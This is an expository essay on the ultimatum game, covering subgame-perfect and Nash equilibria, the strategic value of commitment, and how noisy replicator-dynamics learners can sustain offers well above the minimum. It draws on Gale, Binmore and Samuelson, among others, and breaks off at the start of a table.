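# Learning Agents in the Ultimatum Game, Compared with Agents That Can Commit

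## The ultimatum game, its equilibria and the value of commitment

The ultimatum game is a bargaining game in which one player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share of a fixed sum. If the responder accepts, they divide the sum as proposed. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. There is no counter-offer or second round. Economists have used the game since the early 1980s to test bargaining theory, because the theory makes a precise prediction about it and people in laboratory experiments behave differently.

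The ultimatum game is one of the smallest games in which we can study what a threat is worth. The responder's only power is to refuse, and if she does, she loses whatever she was offered. A proposer who expects her to accept any positive offer has no reason to offer much. If she could commit beforehand to refusing low offers, and the proposer could see that she had, she would have the advantage. Many divisions between these two extremes are also Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player would gain by changing strategy alone.

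### Forty units to divide

In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) set the pie at 40 units and let the proposer offer any whole number from 1 to 40. If the responder accepts an offer of *i*, she gets *i* and the proposer keeps 40 − *i*.

A complete plan for the responder would list a yes or a no for each of the forty possible offers. There are more than a trillion such plans, and most are bizarre, such as accepting 7, refusing 8 and accepting 9. Gale and colleagues therefore consider only plans in which the responder accepts every offer of at least some threshold *j* and refuses everything below it. Other authors call this threshold the minimum acceptable offer. An offer *i* yields the payoffs (40 − *i*, *i*) if *i* ≥ *j* and (0, 0) otherwise, with the proposer's payoff written first.

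A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only their own. An offer of 10 and a threshold of 10 are one example. The proposer keeps 30. If he offered 9 he would get nothing, and if he offered 11 he would keep only 29. The responder gets 10. She would still get 10 if she lowered her threshold to 3, and would get nothing if she raised it to 11. The same argument applies whenever the offer equals the threshold, such as when both are 20 or 35. It applies even when both are 40, because the proposer keeps nothing but would also keep nothing with any other offer.

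A pair is not an equilibrium if the offer and threshold differ. When the offer exceeds the threshold, the proposer can lower it to the threshold and keep the difference. When the offer is below the threshold, both players get nothing, and the responder would do better to lower her threshold and accept the offer. So if each player sticks to a single strategy, the game has exactly forty Nash equilibria, from (1, 1) to (40, 40), which cover every division the rules allow.

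Most game theorists would strike out thirty-nine of these. In the equilibrium (10, 10) the responder plans to refuse an offer of 4. If a proposer did put 4 in front of her, refusing would lose her 4 units and win her nothing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium without such plans: every planned response would still be best if the moment for it came. The standard way to find one is backward induction, which means solving the last move first. Here the last move is the responder's, and accepting any positive offer beats refusing it, so her threshold must be 1. One step back, a proposer who knows this offers 1. Only (1, 1) survives, and the proposer walks away with 39 of the 40 units. (Gale and colleagues leave out an offer of zero because the responder would be indifferent to it, which would add a second solution almost identical to this one.)

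Comparing thresholds directly gives the same answer. An offer of 15 earns the responder 15 whether her threshold is 1 or 10, but an offer of 4 earns her 4 with a threshold of 1 and nothing with a threshold of 10. The threshold of 10 does not do better against any offer. A strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse is weakly dominated, and every threshold above 1 is weakly dominated by the threshold of 1. Gale and colleagues point out that the proposer will make the minimal offer as long as he believes the responder will avoid weakly dominated strategies.

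That belief is undemanding, which makes the case for the subgame-perfect outcome look very strong. The case also avoids a common objection to backward induction, that in longer games players must keep treating each other as perfectly rational after seeing evidence to the contrary. Each player in the ultimatum game moves only once, so no such evidence can accumulate.

The qualifier "weakly" still matters, because a plan to refuse 4 lowers the responder's payoff only if someone offers her 4. A responder who reasons about the game will discard the plan however rare low offers are, because it can only hurt her. It is less clear that an agent that learns only from experience would discard it, since it may receive very few low offers.

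### The game with two offers

Forty offers and forty thresholds are awkward to analyse by hand, so Gale and colleagues also study a version with a pie of 4 and only two offers. A high offer splits the pie evenly, and the responder accepts it automatically. If the responder accepts a low offer, the proposer gets 3 and she gets 1. If she refuses it, both get nothing. *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Napel, 2002) uses the same payoffs. The table lists the proposer's payoff first.

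| | Responder would accept a low offer | Responder would refuse a low offer |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer offers high** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Proposer offers low** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If each player sticks to one strategy, there are two Nash equilibria. In one, the proposer offers low and the responder accepts. In the other, the proposer offers high because the responder would refuse a low offer. A high offer to a responder who would accept a low one is not an equilibrium, since the proposer could offer low and earn 3 instead of 2.

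For the study of learning it helps to picture a large population of proposers who meet responders at random. Let *x* be the share of proposers who offer high, and *y* the share of responders who would accept a low offer. A high offer earns its proposer 2 for certain. A low offer earns him 3 with probability *y* and otherwise nothing, which is 3*y* on average. Offering high is therefore at least as good as offering low when

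3*y* ≤ 2, that is, when *y* ≤ 2/3.

A responder's willingness to accept a low offer affects her earnings only when she receives one, which happens with probability 1 − *x*. A willing responder therefore earns 1 − *x* more, on average, than one who refuses. If some proposers offer low, willing responders earn strictly more, so in equilibrium every responder must be willing, and every proposer should then offer low. This gives the single point (*x*, *y*) = (0, 1), which is the subgame-perfect equilibrium. If no proposer offers low, then *x* = 1 and every responder earns 2 whether or not she would accept a low offer, so no responder has a reason to change. The proposers have no reason to change either, provided that at most two thirds of responders would accept a low offer. Every point on the line from (1, 2/3) to (1, 0) is therefore a Nash equilibrium with an even split.

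On that line, as many as two in three responders may be soft, meaning that they would accept the low offer. The remaining third, who would reject it, are enough to secure the even split for all responders. An observer could not tell one point on the line from another by watching play, because at every point all offers are high and responders accept them all. The points differ only in how many responders would accept the low offer, which nobody makes.

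The forty-offer game also has equilibria of this mixed kind, and they can require only a few responders to insist on the full offer. Suppose that every proposer offers 10 and keeps 30. A proposer who cuts the offer to 1 keeps 39 if the responder accepts, so he gains only if more than 30/39 of responders, about 77%, would accept 1. If he cuts it to 9, he keeps 31, so he gains only if more than 30/31 of responders, about 97%, would accept 9. A little over 3% of responders insisting on 10 is therefore enough to deter the cut to 9, as long as enough of the others have thresholds spread out below 10 to deter larger cuts.

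### Two opposite outcomes of commitment

The responders in these equilibria are ready to refuse, and the proposers act accordingly, but none of the responders has bound herself to anything. Commitment means binding oneself in advance to an action one would not choose when the moment came. In the classic treatment, *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

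His example is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, the buyer achieves little by saying that he will go no higher. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than it is worth to him. His claim that he will go no higher is now true, and he only has to show the seller the contract to prove it.

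In the ultimatum game, commitment can produce either of two opposite results, so "the commitment outcome" is ambiguous unless one says who is committed.

In the ordinary ultimatum game, the proposer is the one who can commit. The rules make his offer final, so he could not improve it after a refusal even if he wanted to. The responder must then choose between one unit and nothing, and the split is 39 to 1. Schelling describes a culture in which everyone accepts "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Bargaining there is entirely a matter of making a firm offer first, because the other side can only accept or refuse it, and will accept.

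Suppose the responder can irrevocably commit to a threshold, and the proposer sees it before he makes his offer. She chooses 39. He offers 39 and keeps 1, because he would get nothing if he offered less. At a threshold of 40 he would get nothing either way, so she could no longer count on his agreement. The resulting split is the reverse of the ordinary one, although the pie and the payoffs are unchanged. The pair (39, 39) was already one of the forty Nash equilibria of the game without commitment, but commitment makes the responder's threat to reject lower offers credible.

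Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, work out the reversal for a laboratory game over 12 euros. If bargaining fails, the proposer still receives 2 euros and the responder receives nothing. Without commitment, self-interested players who reason backwards should end with the proposer taking all 12 euros. If the responder can commit to a demand first, she should demand 10 euros and leave the proposer 2. If she demanded more, he would do better by letting bargaining fail.

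Committing to a threshold helps the responder only if the proposer can see it. In the baseline treatment of the same experiment, the responder also writes down her minimum before the proposer moves, but he does not see it. Moving first gains her nothing, because her number cannot influence his offer. Schelling calls it a needless surrender of flexibility to make a commitment that the other side cannot recognise.

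A commitment must also be hard to undo. Schelling points out that the house buyer's bet is weak in this respect, because the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, adding that otherwise he will sell at $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing.

People given this power use it with some restraint. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment with 288 participants, responders who could commit in view of the proposer mostly asked for about half of the 12 euros, and nobody asked for 10. Proposers in the ordinary version of the game made far more aggressive demands, although in theory their position was the same. The reversed split therefore describes how ideal players would behave, but poorly predicts what students in Jena would do.

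When both sides can commit, they can both end up with nothing. If the proposer dividing the 40 units has committed to keep at least 30, and the responder has committed to refuse anything under 30, their demands total 60 and no division satisfies both. Either commitment would have succeeded if the other party had seen it in time and had still been free to respond. In Schelling's version, the two parties bargain by post. Each commitment is binding once signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives, so there is no sale if both sign before the post comes.

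A proposer can avoid this by not committing at all, and Chlaß and Miettinen show that in the 12-euro game he should. He makes his offer after seeing the responder's demand, so he can always match it. Binding himself beforehand to more than 2 euros never earns him more than waiting, and it earns him less whenever the two demands clash. Such a commitment is therefore weakly dominated, as is refusing a positive offer. Yet if each player expects the other to demand 6, demanding 6 is a best reply for both, so the fair split is also an equilibrium. The order of moves makes it safe for this proposer to wait. Parties who cannot count on seeing the other's commitment first are under pressure to commit early, and the argument about commitment races between AI systems starts from that pressure.

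### The first experiment

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports the earliest well-known test of the basic game. The most common offer was half the money. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, inexperienced subjects divided 4 or 10 German marks, 7 of the 21 proposers offered an equal split, and the average offer was 37%. When subjects played again a week later, only 2 of 21 offered half, the average fell to 32%, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers.

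These are small numbers, but later experimenters found much the same pattern, and Gale and colleagues accept that the data are no longer in doubt. In the second week, which is more interesting for a theory of learning, offers fell, as one would expect if proposers were gradually learning to play the subgame-perfect outcome. But offers were still far from that outcome, and almost a quarter of responders turned down money. One repetition is too few to show where offers would have settled.

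A popular explanation is that people care about fairness and will give up money to punish a low offer. Gale and colleagues object that a suitable notion of fairness can justify almost any division, and that the explanation leaves open where that notion came from. They propose studying how people, or simpler agents, come to play as they do.

### Learners and committers

This proposal draws on Binmore's distinction between reaching an equilibrium by reasoning, which he calls eductive, and reaching it by trial and error, which he calls evolutive. Backward induction and the deletion of weakly dominated strategies are forms of reasoning, and an agent that has never analyzed the game has no particular reason to follow either.

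An adaptive learner is an agent of that sort, because its behaviour shifts gradually towards what has worked well, without the agent working out the game. Gale and colleagues model their agents as stimulus-response mechanisms. When such an agent recognises a game, it plays the strategy it currently associates with games of that kind. Between games it occasionally revises the strategy, using a fixed rule that takes into account how well the alternatives have been doing.

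Napel studies an even simpler player, which remembers only its last action, the payoff from it, and an aspiration level, a running standard for a good enough payoff. If the payoff met the standard, the player repeats the action; if not, it switches with some probability. It need not know that another player exists. A proposer of this type does no backward induction, and a responder of this type does not even maximise her payoff when facing a low offer.

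The idealized committer, at the other end, can bind itself at will, make this known, and foresee how others will respond. It belongs to Schelling's "cross my heart" culture, a model that leaves out the practical difficulties of commitment. In practice, whether a bargainer can find a workable way to commit depends on who the parties are and what their laws and institutions allow. An idealized committer facing an agent that can only respond to its commitment takes 39 of the 40 units, whether it is the proposer or the responder. Two idealized committers that bind themselves without seeing each other's commitments may well end with nothing.

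The rules of the game determine much less of the outcome for adaptive learners. They could reach any of the forty matched pairs, or any of the mixtures in which a stubborn minority keeps the offer from falling, and no learner compares all of these and picks one. The question is which split they reach, and how close it comes to either of the lopsided splits that an agent that can commit would obtain.

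## Why learning can leave the readiness to refuse in place

In the two-offer game, which is small enough to analyze exactly, adaptive learners can settle on the even split and stay there, although a responder never gains by refusing a low offer. Gale and colleagues show this with one equation for each population. As before, *x* is the share of proposers who offer high, and *y* is the share of responders who would accept a low offer.

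### The learning equations

Both equations are replicator dynamics, which come from biology. A strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. With payoffs of 2 for a high offer and 3*y* for a low one, proposers average 2*x* + 3*y*(1 − *x*), and the high offer beats that average by (1 − *x*)(2 − 3*y*). Multiplying by the current share of high offers gives its rate of change, written *x*′:

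*x*′ = *x*(1 − *x*)(2 − 3*y*).

For responders, the advantage of being willing to accept is 1 − *x*, and the same calculation gives

*y*′ = *y*(1 − *y*)(1 − *x*).

In the first equation, 2 − 3*y* is a high offer's payoff minus a low offer's, so high offers spread while it is positive. The equation includes the product *x*(1 − *x*) because learners copy one another. Change is slow when nearly all proposers make the same offer, since either few are left to switch or few are there to copy. The product *y*(1 − *y*) has the same effect for responders.

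The term 1 − *x* appears in both equations, but in the second it is the payoff gap between accepting and refusing low offers. If half of all responders would refuse a low offer, a proposer who offers low loses half a unit per game on average, however many other proposers offer high. But if 99% of offers are high, a responder who is ready to refuse loses one unit only once in a hundred games. With *y* at one half, the willingness to accept grows at a rate of 0.125 when half of the offers are high, and at 0.0025 when 99% are. As *x* approaches 1, the pressure on responders to become more accepting disappears because they receive hardly any low offers.

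Gale and colleagues derive the equations from a rule of thumb that doesn't require agents to calculate these gaps. Now and then an agent compares its payoff with an aspiration level, which varies at random within a fixed range. If the payoff falls short, the agent copies a randomly chosen member of its own population. Agents whose strategy earns more fall short less often, so they are less likely to abandon it. In a large population, this rule produces the replicator equations, and learning is slower when the range of aspirations is wider. The rule requires agents to see what others in their role do. Laboratory subjects usually cannot, so Gale and colleagues present the rule as a model of how customs spread through a society.

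### Learning without noise

Dividing one equation by the other shows that *y*²(1 − *y*)/*x* stays constant as the two populations learn, so we can calculate exactly where each starting point leads. Suppose that 90% of proposers initially offer high (*x* = 0.9) and 40% of responders would accept a low offer (*y* = 0.4). The constant is then about 0.107. Low offers earn less than high ones and disappear, while the willingness to accept them rises slowly. When *x* reaches 1, *y*²(1 − *y*) must equal 0.107, so *y* is about 0.43. Learning stops there, having removed every low offer but raised the willingness to accept one by only three percentage points.

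Other starting points lead to the subgame-perfect outcome. If both populations start evenly divided, responders become accepting faster than low offers disappear. Once *y* passes two thirds, low offers pay better than high ones, so proposers switch to them, and the remaining stubborn responders come under heavy pressure to accept. If responders start evenly divided, the even split survives only if more than about 84% of proposers start by offering high. Exactly one third of the square of possible starting points leads to the even split.

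Gale and colleagues do not think this is enough to challenge the subgame-perfect prediction. In the replicator dynamics a strategy that dies out never returns, so the even split might survive only because the low offers that would have taught responders to accept them have disappeared. The populations can also drift along the line of even-split equilibria. If a few responders become more accepting for some unrelated reason, nothing brings them back, and a series of such chance changes could move *y* past two thirds. A convincing case has to show that the even split survives when some proposers keep making low offers.

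### Adding noise

Noise is a steady inflow of strategies that agents have not selected for their payoff. In this model it comes from agents who mistake the ultimatum game for some other game when they revise their behaviour, and so pick up a habit that does not suit it. Gale and colleagues assume that such agents are equally likely to end up with either strategy. Noise therefore moves each population towards an even mix:

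*x*′ = *x*(1 − *x*)(2 − 3*y*) + *p*(½ − *x*)

*y*′ = *y*(1 − *y*)(1 − *x*) + *r*(½ − *y*)

Here *p* is the noise among proposers and *r* the noise among responders, each divided by that population's speed of learning. (If the speeds differ, one equation runs faster than the other, but the points at which both come to rest are the same.)

Noise among proposers alone would lead to the subgame-perfect outcome. A few proposers would always make low offers, so responders willing to accept them would always do slightly better than those who refuse. The share of willing responders would keep growing slowly and eventually pass two thirds. This is the intuition behind the usual view that occasional mistakes gradually eliminate an equilibrium that rests on weakly dominated strategies.

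Noise among responders can counteract this. When more than half of them would accept a low offer, noise turns more accepting responders into refusing ones than the reverse. This is drift, a change in behaviour that noise causes where payoff differences are too small to correct it. Whether the even split lasts depends on which effect is stronger while *y* is between one half and two thirds.

The balance can be worked out in two steps. When *x* is close to 1, noise adds low offers at a rate of about *p*/2, and learning removes them at a rate of about (1 − *x*)(2 − 3*y*). The share of low offers therefore settles at

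1 − *x* = *p* / (2(2 − 3*y*)).

This share grows as *y* approaches two thirds, because low offers then cost their proposers less and last longer. Among responders, learning raises *y* at the rate *y*(1 − *y*)(1 − *x*), and noise lowers it at the rate *r*(*y* − ½). Setting these two rates equal and substituting for 1 − *x* gives

*r*/*p* = *y*(1 − *y*) / ((2 − 3*y*)(2*y* − 1)).

The right-hand side grows without bound as *y* approaches one half from above or two thirds from below. Between these values, it reaches a minimum of 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83, at *y* = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. The populations have no rest points near the even split if the ratio of responder noise to proposer noise is below this minimum, and two if it is above.

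### A ratio of ten

With ten times as much noise among responders as among proposers, the condition becomes 59*y*² − 69*y* + 20 = 0. Its solutions are about 0.53 and 0.64. The table shows the rates at and around these values, in ten-thousandths per unit of time, when *p* is 0.001 and *r* is 0.01.

| Responders who would accept a low offer (*y*) | Low offers | Rise in *y* from learning | Fall in *y* from noise | Result |
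|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10% | 2.5 | 0 | *y* rises |
| 0.53 | 0.12% | 3.0 | 3.0 | balance, stable |
| 0.60 | 0.25% | 6.0 | 10.0 | *y* falls |
| 0.64 | 0.60% | 13.9 | 13.9 | balance, unstable |
| 0.65 | 1.00% | 22.8 | 15.0 | *y* rises |

The first balance corrects small disturbances. If *y* falls below 0.53, learning raises it again, and if it climbs to 0.60, noise brings it back down. At 0.64 a small disturbance grows. Slightly above that value, low offers are common enough that responders learn to accept them faster than noise can reverse the learning. As more responders accept, low offers become less risky to try, and the populations end up close to the subgame-perfect outcome. That outcome is also stable at this ratio, so where the populations end up still depends on where they start.

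Both rates are proportional to the overall amount of noise. Making *p* and *r* ten times smaller leaves the two balances at the same values of *y* and moves *x* closer to 1. The stable point therefore persists even when noise is very small, provided the ratio of *p* to *r* stays the same. Near the even split, the pressure on responders comes only from low offers that noise has produced, so this pressure shrinks in proportion to the noise.

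Learning can leave responders ready to refuse low offers, but this does not explain why people actually turn money down, because refusals are rare at the stable point in the table. About 47% of responders there would refuse a low offer, but only 0.12% of offers are low, so a refusal occurs in about one meeting in 1,700. With ten times more noise in both populations, the case that Gale and colleagues draw, a refusal occurs in about one meeting in 175. In the table's case, being ready to refuse lowers a responder's earnings by about 0.0012 units per game, out of an average of nearly 2.

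Refusals in Güth's experiment were far more common than they would be at any such resting point, so they need a different explanation. Gale and colleagues treat persistent refusals as a sign that people are still learning. People arrive with habits from everyday bargaining, where refusing can earn them a reputation for toughness or leave them free to look for a better deal, and they need time to adapt to a game without those benefits.

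With equal noise in the two populations, the even split does not last, because learning now raises the willingness to accept faster than noise lowers it at every value of *y* between one half and two thirds. The populations may still spend a long time near the even split, since *y* changes slowly when low offers are rare, and the delay grows as they become rarer. Someone who stopped watching too early would wrongly conclude that the even split was stable. Van Schoor (2025), in *Evolutionary Models of the Ultimatum Game*, makes the same point by changing only the proposers' noise. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1, while responder noise stays at 0.1, eliminates the resting point near the even split.

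### Why responders might be noisier

Gale and colleagues justify a ratio of nearly six by what each player has at stake. They reason that agents who play many different games, and cannot give full attention to all of them, will take more care to identify a game correctly when a mistake would lose them more. Near the even split, a proposer who offers low by mistake has a substantial chance of ending up with nothing, whereas a responder who picks up the wrong attitude to low offers will probably never find out.

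They turn this into a formula. If λ is the difference between the best and worst average payoffs that a player could get from its strategies, given what the other population is doing, the player's noise is

αβ / (α + λ).

Noise is at its maximum, β, when nothing is at stake. It falls as the stakes rise, reaching half the maximum when λ equals α. A small α therefore describes agents who become careful even when little is at stake.

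Suppose that nearly all offers are high and half of responders would accept a low one. A high offer earns the proposer 2 and a low offer earns him 1.5 on average, so he has 0.5 at stake. The responder has almost nothing at stake. The maximum β cancels out of the ratio of her noise to his, which is (α + 0.5)/α. This ratio is 51 if α is 0.01 but only 1.5 if α is 1. Gale and colleagues prove that a stable point exists near the even split if α is small enough and β is close to zero. In their example, α and β are both 0.01 and *y* settles at about 0.505.

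Putting this ratio into the earlier condition gives an upper limit on α of roughly 0.06 if both populations learn at the same speed. Proposers would have to halve their error rate once about 0.06 of a unit was at stake, in a game with payoffs of up to 3. That requires close attention from agents whose errors are supposed to come from inattention. The argument about stakes makes it plausible that responders are noisier, but it does not show that they are noisy enough.

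The ratio also depends on how fast each side learns, because *p* and *r* measure noise relative to learning speed. If proposers learn three times as fast as responders, a raw noise ratio of two gives an adjusted ratio of six. Van Schoor cites several learning experiments in which proposers adapted much faster than responders. Part of that difference may arise because a responder who rarely sees a low offer has little to learn from. The model already includes this effect through the factor 1 − *x*, so counting it again as a slower learning speed would make the adjusted ratio too high.

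Van Schoor is sceptical of the asymmetry for a related reason. He rederives the equations by assuming that individuals copy successful peers, and finds that the parameters that produce the result imply unreasonably large differences between individual proposers and responders. He concludes that the model gives good reason not to expect learners to reach the subgame-perfect outcome within any realistic time, but much weaker reason to expect them to stay at another outcome permanently. The calculation for α in the two-offer game supports the same conclusion.

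### Payoffs that change the answer

The critical ratio of 5.83 applies to one set of payoffs. Gale and colleagues consider what happens if a proposer whose low offer is accepted earns 5 instead of 3. Against evenly divided responders, a low offer now earns 2.5 on average, while a high offer still earns 2. A high offer earns at least as much as a low one only if at most two fifths of responders would accept the low one. Noise moves responders past that threshold towards one half, so learning leads to the subgame-perfect outcome whatever the noise ratio. The result changes at a payoff of 4, where the two offers earn the same against an even mix.

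A larger pie also makes the high offer easier to sustain. Van Schoor points out that if the pie grows from 4 to 5 while the offers remain 1 and 2, a proposer risks 3 units to gain one more. One refusing responder in four is then enough to deter him, down from one in three. The same calculation gives a critical noise ratio of about 1.87, compared with 5.83 for the original pie. With a pie of 6 the ratio is exactly 1, and with a pie of 7 it is about 0.65, so equal noise would suffice. The high offer of 2 is no longer half of these larger pies, however. The even split fails under equal noise in the original game because the proposer gains a lot from a successful low offer compared with what he loses from a failed one.

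Some evidence from people comes from a related game, the best-shot game, in which one contribution is enough to provide something that benefits both players. In Gale and colleagues' two-choice version, a first mover who contributes earns 0.4 and leaves the second mover 3.7. If he does not contribute, the second mover can either contribute, which reverses the payoffs, or refuse, which leaves both with nothing. Threatening to refuse would help her as it helps a responder in the ultimatum game. But the first mover gives in only if fewer than about 11% of second movers would contribute, and in an even mix half of them would. The model therefore predicts the subgame-perfect outcome, in which only the second mover contributes.

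Prasnikar and Roth found this contrast in experiments that Gale and colleagues discuss. The subjects came close to subgame-perfect play in the best-shot game but stayed far from it in the ultimatum game. Prasnikar and Roth attribute the difference to concerns about fairness, which strategic incentives outweigh in the best-shot game but not in the ultimatum game. Gale and colleagues explain it by drift, without assuming that players care about fairness, but they offered this explanation after the results were known. Their model can fit both games, but the comparison does not show which explanation is right.

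### The direction of the noise

Responder noise protects the even split only if it moves responders towards a mix in which enough of them refuse low offers. With the original payoffs, no noise ratio would keep the even split stable if noisy responders accepted low offers at least two thirds of the time. The assumed even mix, in which half accept, is well below that limit. If only three in ten accepted, the critical ratio would fall from 5.83 to about 1.24. Gale and colleagues note that even with the payoff of 5, the high offer could survive if noisy responders were likely enough to refuse.

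Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) make this point much more strongly in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*. They argue that the original results come mainly from this bias in the noise, and less from the fact that mistakes cost proposers more than responders. Selection favours low thresholds, so an agent that picks a new threshold at random from the full range will usually pick a higher one than the population has. They consider this bias a poor basis for explaining why anyone refuses.

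In the two-offer game, both ingredients are necessary. If noise did not tend to create refusing responders, nothing would oppose the slow rise in *y*. If refusing lowered a responder's payoff by the same amount in every game, a small amount of noise could not offset that loss, even if the noise favored refusal. The objection therefore does not refute the mechanism, but anyone who applies it needs independent grounds for thinking that inattentive responders would often refuse. The equations do not provide those grounds, though habits from other kinds of bargaining might.

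*A Model of Evolutionary Drift* (Uriarte, 2003) uses a different source of noise. Some of its agents judge their success by how many others in their population act as they do, and become less likely to switch as their strategy becomes more common. This noise does not push a population towards an even mix, and with suitable parameters it can stabilise equilibria that depend on a threat, even when very few mixtures of behaviour would support them, as in the best-shot game. Predicting where learners will settle therefore requires a theory of their mistakes as well as of their learning.

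### Learners that respond to any difference

The exact form of the learning rule matters less than the form of the noise. Gale and colleagues argue that a similar stable point will appear under almost any rule in which strategies grow smoothly with their payoff advantage and stop growing when the advantage is zero. Binmore and Samuelson (1999), in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, extend the analysis to other games with connected sets of equilibria, where the equilibria differ only in what players would do in situations that never arise. They give a sufficient condition for drift to create stable resting points near such a set.

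*The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* (2019) shows that a simple form of noise can make replicator dynamics with several populations settle near equilibria that they would not otherwise approach. It also notes that similar terms arise in some formulations of Q-learning, a learning algorithm that keeps running estimates of the reward from each action. The result does not hold for all games and concerns only one form of noise, so it does not guarantee that a given algorithm would sustain the even split.

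The important exception is a population that switches at once to whichever strategy currently earns the most. These responders lose the readiness to refuse as soon as low offers begin to appear, because they act on any payoff difference they can detect, however small. If one offer in a thousand is low, accepting low offers earns only a thousandth of a unit more per game than refusing them, yet every responder who is not acting on noise becomes willing to accept. Proposers then earn more from low offers, and the even split collapses. The readiness to refuse survives among agents that respond weakly to such small differences.

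## Forty offers, finite populations and the choice of noise

The two-offer game shows that responders' willingness to refuse a low offer can last, but not how much they gain from it, because the only alternative to the low offer is an even split. With forty possible offers, learners could settle on any of forty divisions. Gale and colleagues computed this version numerically, tracking the share of proposers making each offer and the share of responders using each of forty thresholds. They used the same replicator dynamics and kind of noise as in the smaller game.

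### Where forty offers settle

Each run began with every offer and every threshold equally common. Agents affected by noise were equally likely to pick up any of the forty strategies. Gale and colleagues let the share of agents using each strategy evolve until the first fifteen decimal places stopped changing. By then, nearly all proposers in a run were making the same offer. The table gives that offer for each combination of noise levels.

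| | Responder noise 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposer noise 0.1** | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **0.01** | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **0.001** | 9 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| **0.0001** | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| **None** | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Without noise, the offer settles at 9, or 22.5% of the pie. With equal noise in the two populations, it settles at 7, whether the noise is 0.1 or 0.0001. If proposers are ten times noisier than responders, the offer falls to 2 or 3, and if they are a hundred times noisier, it falls to 1. As in the two-offer game, the ratio of the two noise levels matters far more than their size.

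When the usual offer is 9, responders' thresholds stay spread from 1 to 9 instead of converging on one value. Hardly any are higher than 9, so refusals are very rare. The offer stays at 9 because some responders would refuse 8. A proposer who cuts his offer from 9 to 8 keeps 32 instead of 31 if the responder accepts, so the cut raises his average payoff only if fewer than one responder in 32 would refuse it. When van Schoor reran the model with responders ten times noisier than proposers, about 10.5% of responders refused anything below 9, more than three times the share needed to keep the offer there.

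Gale and colleagues then let the noise depend on the stakes, using the formula αβ/(α + λ) from the two-offer game. They tried sixteen combinations of α between 0.01 and 10 and β between 0.001 and 1, and the offer settled at 9 every time. This result held across a much wider range of α than the two-offer result, which required α below about 0.06.

A larger gap in noise does not explain the difference. When the usual offer is 9, a proposer can earn anything from 0 to 31 depending on his offer, so he has 31 units at stake. A responder has 9 at stake, because she would get almost nothing with a threshold above 9. Her noise can therefore be at most 31/9, or about 3.4, times his. The ratio could be far higher in the two-offer game, where she had almost nothing to lose, but the full game needs less asymmetry. Equal noise already sustains an offer of 7, and a ratio of between about 2 and 3.4 was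 enough for 9 in these sixteen runs.

### Dependence on the starting point

A uniform start is an arbitrary choice, so Gale and colleagues also ran the model from 1,600 other starting points, with stake-dependent noise (α = 1, β = 0.1). In each run, all proposers began with the same offer and all responders with the same threshold. If the initial threshold was 10 or less, the final offer equalled that threshold, whatever the proposers had first offered.

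Responders gained nothing by starting with a threshold above 10. If the initial offer and threshold were both at least 10, the offer ended at 10, or at 9 in a few cases where both began close to 40. If proposers started below 10 and responders far above them, both sides earned almost nothing at first and adjusted quickly. Responders could then concede more, although the final offer was never below the smaller of the two starting values. With this kind of noise, learning limits responders to about a quarter of the pie, but it does not raise a threshold that starts low.

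Gale and colleagues argue that people in a laboratory start in the region that leads to offers of 9 or 10. Everyday bargaining rarely gives the proposer all the power, so the habits people form there should give the responder more than 20%. This is reasonable for people, but it makes the result depend on experience from outside the game. A population that had learned elsewhere to accept any offer would start near the minimum and stay there.

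The final offer of about 20% of the pie depends on the choice of noise. It falls if noise puts more responders on thresholds near zero, and rises if noise puts more on somewhat higher thresholds. Gale and colleagues say they are anxious for readers not to remember their results for this number. They claim that the offer often settles far from the minimum, even when there is very little noise.

### Four time spans

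Populations that eventually reach the minimum spend time at higher offers first. Gale and colleagues also recorded the usual offer when the first five decimal places of the proposers' shares stopped changing. By this looser test, every run from a uniform start had settled at 7 or 9. For example, with proposer noise of 0.01 and responder noise of 0.0001, the offer reached 9 after each agent had reconsidered its strategy about 12 times on average, but later fell to 1.

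Gale and colleagues distinguish four time spans. In the short run, people follow whatever norms the description of the game calls to mind. They begin to learn in the medium run and may reach an equilibrium in the long run. In the ultralong run, rare random shocks move the population from one equilibrium to another, and Gale and colleagues expect the subgame-perfect outcome to prevail. They guess that this would take too long to matter for experiments, and they do not consider the replicator dynamics a useful model of the ultralong run.

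In their view, most experiments capture only the medium run, because in the last rounds offers still vary and responders still refuse some of them. The long-run calculations therefore predict what would happen in much longer experiments.

### Why equal noise sustains 7 of 40

Equal noise destroys the even split in the two-offer game but sustains an offer of 7 out of 40 in the forty-offer game. It is not obvious why more offers should help. An offer of 9 is safe only if at least 1/32 of responders, about 3.1%, would refuse 8, but uniform noise pulls the share of responders at each of the forty thresholds towards 1/40, or 2.5%. Noise therefore seems to pull the crucial group below the required size.

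Van Schoor solves this puzzle by looking only at thresholds up to the usual offer. Responders with higher thresholds earn almost nothing, so learning moves them to thresholds that do earn something, including 9, nearly as fast as noise creates them. They replace the responders that noise took away from those thresholds. Noise pulls the share of responders at each threshold still in use towards one ninth, well above the necessary share.

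The same reasoning works for any usual offer *e*. A proposer who cuts it by one unit keeps 41 − *e* units instead of 40 − *e* if the responder accepts, and gets nothing if she refuses. He has no reason to cut if at least 1/(41 − *e*) of the responders still in play insist on *e*. Noise pulls the share who insist on *e* towards 1/*e*.

| Usual offer | Share who must insist on it | Share towards which noise pulls |
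|---|---|---|
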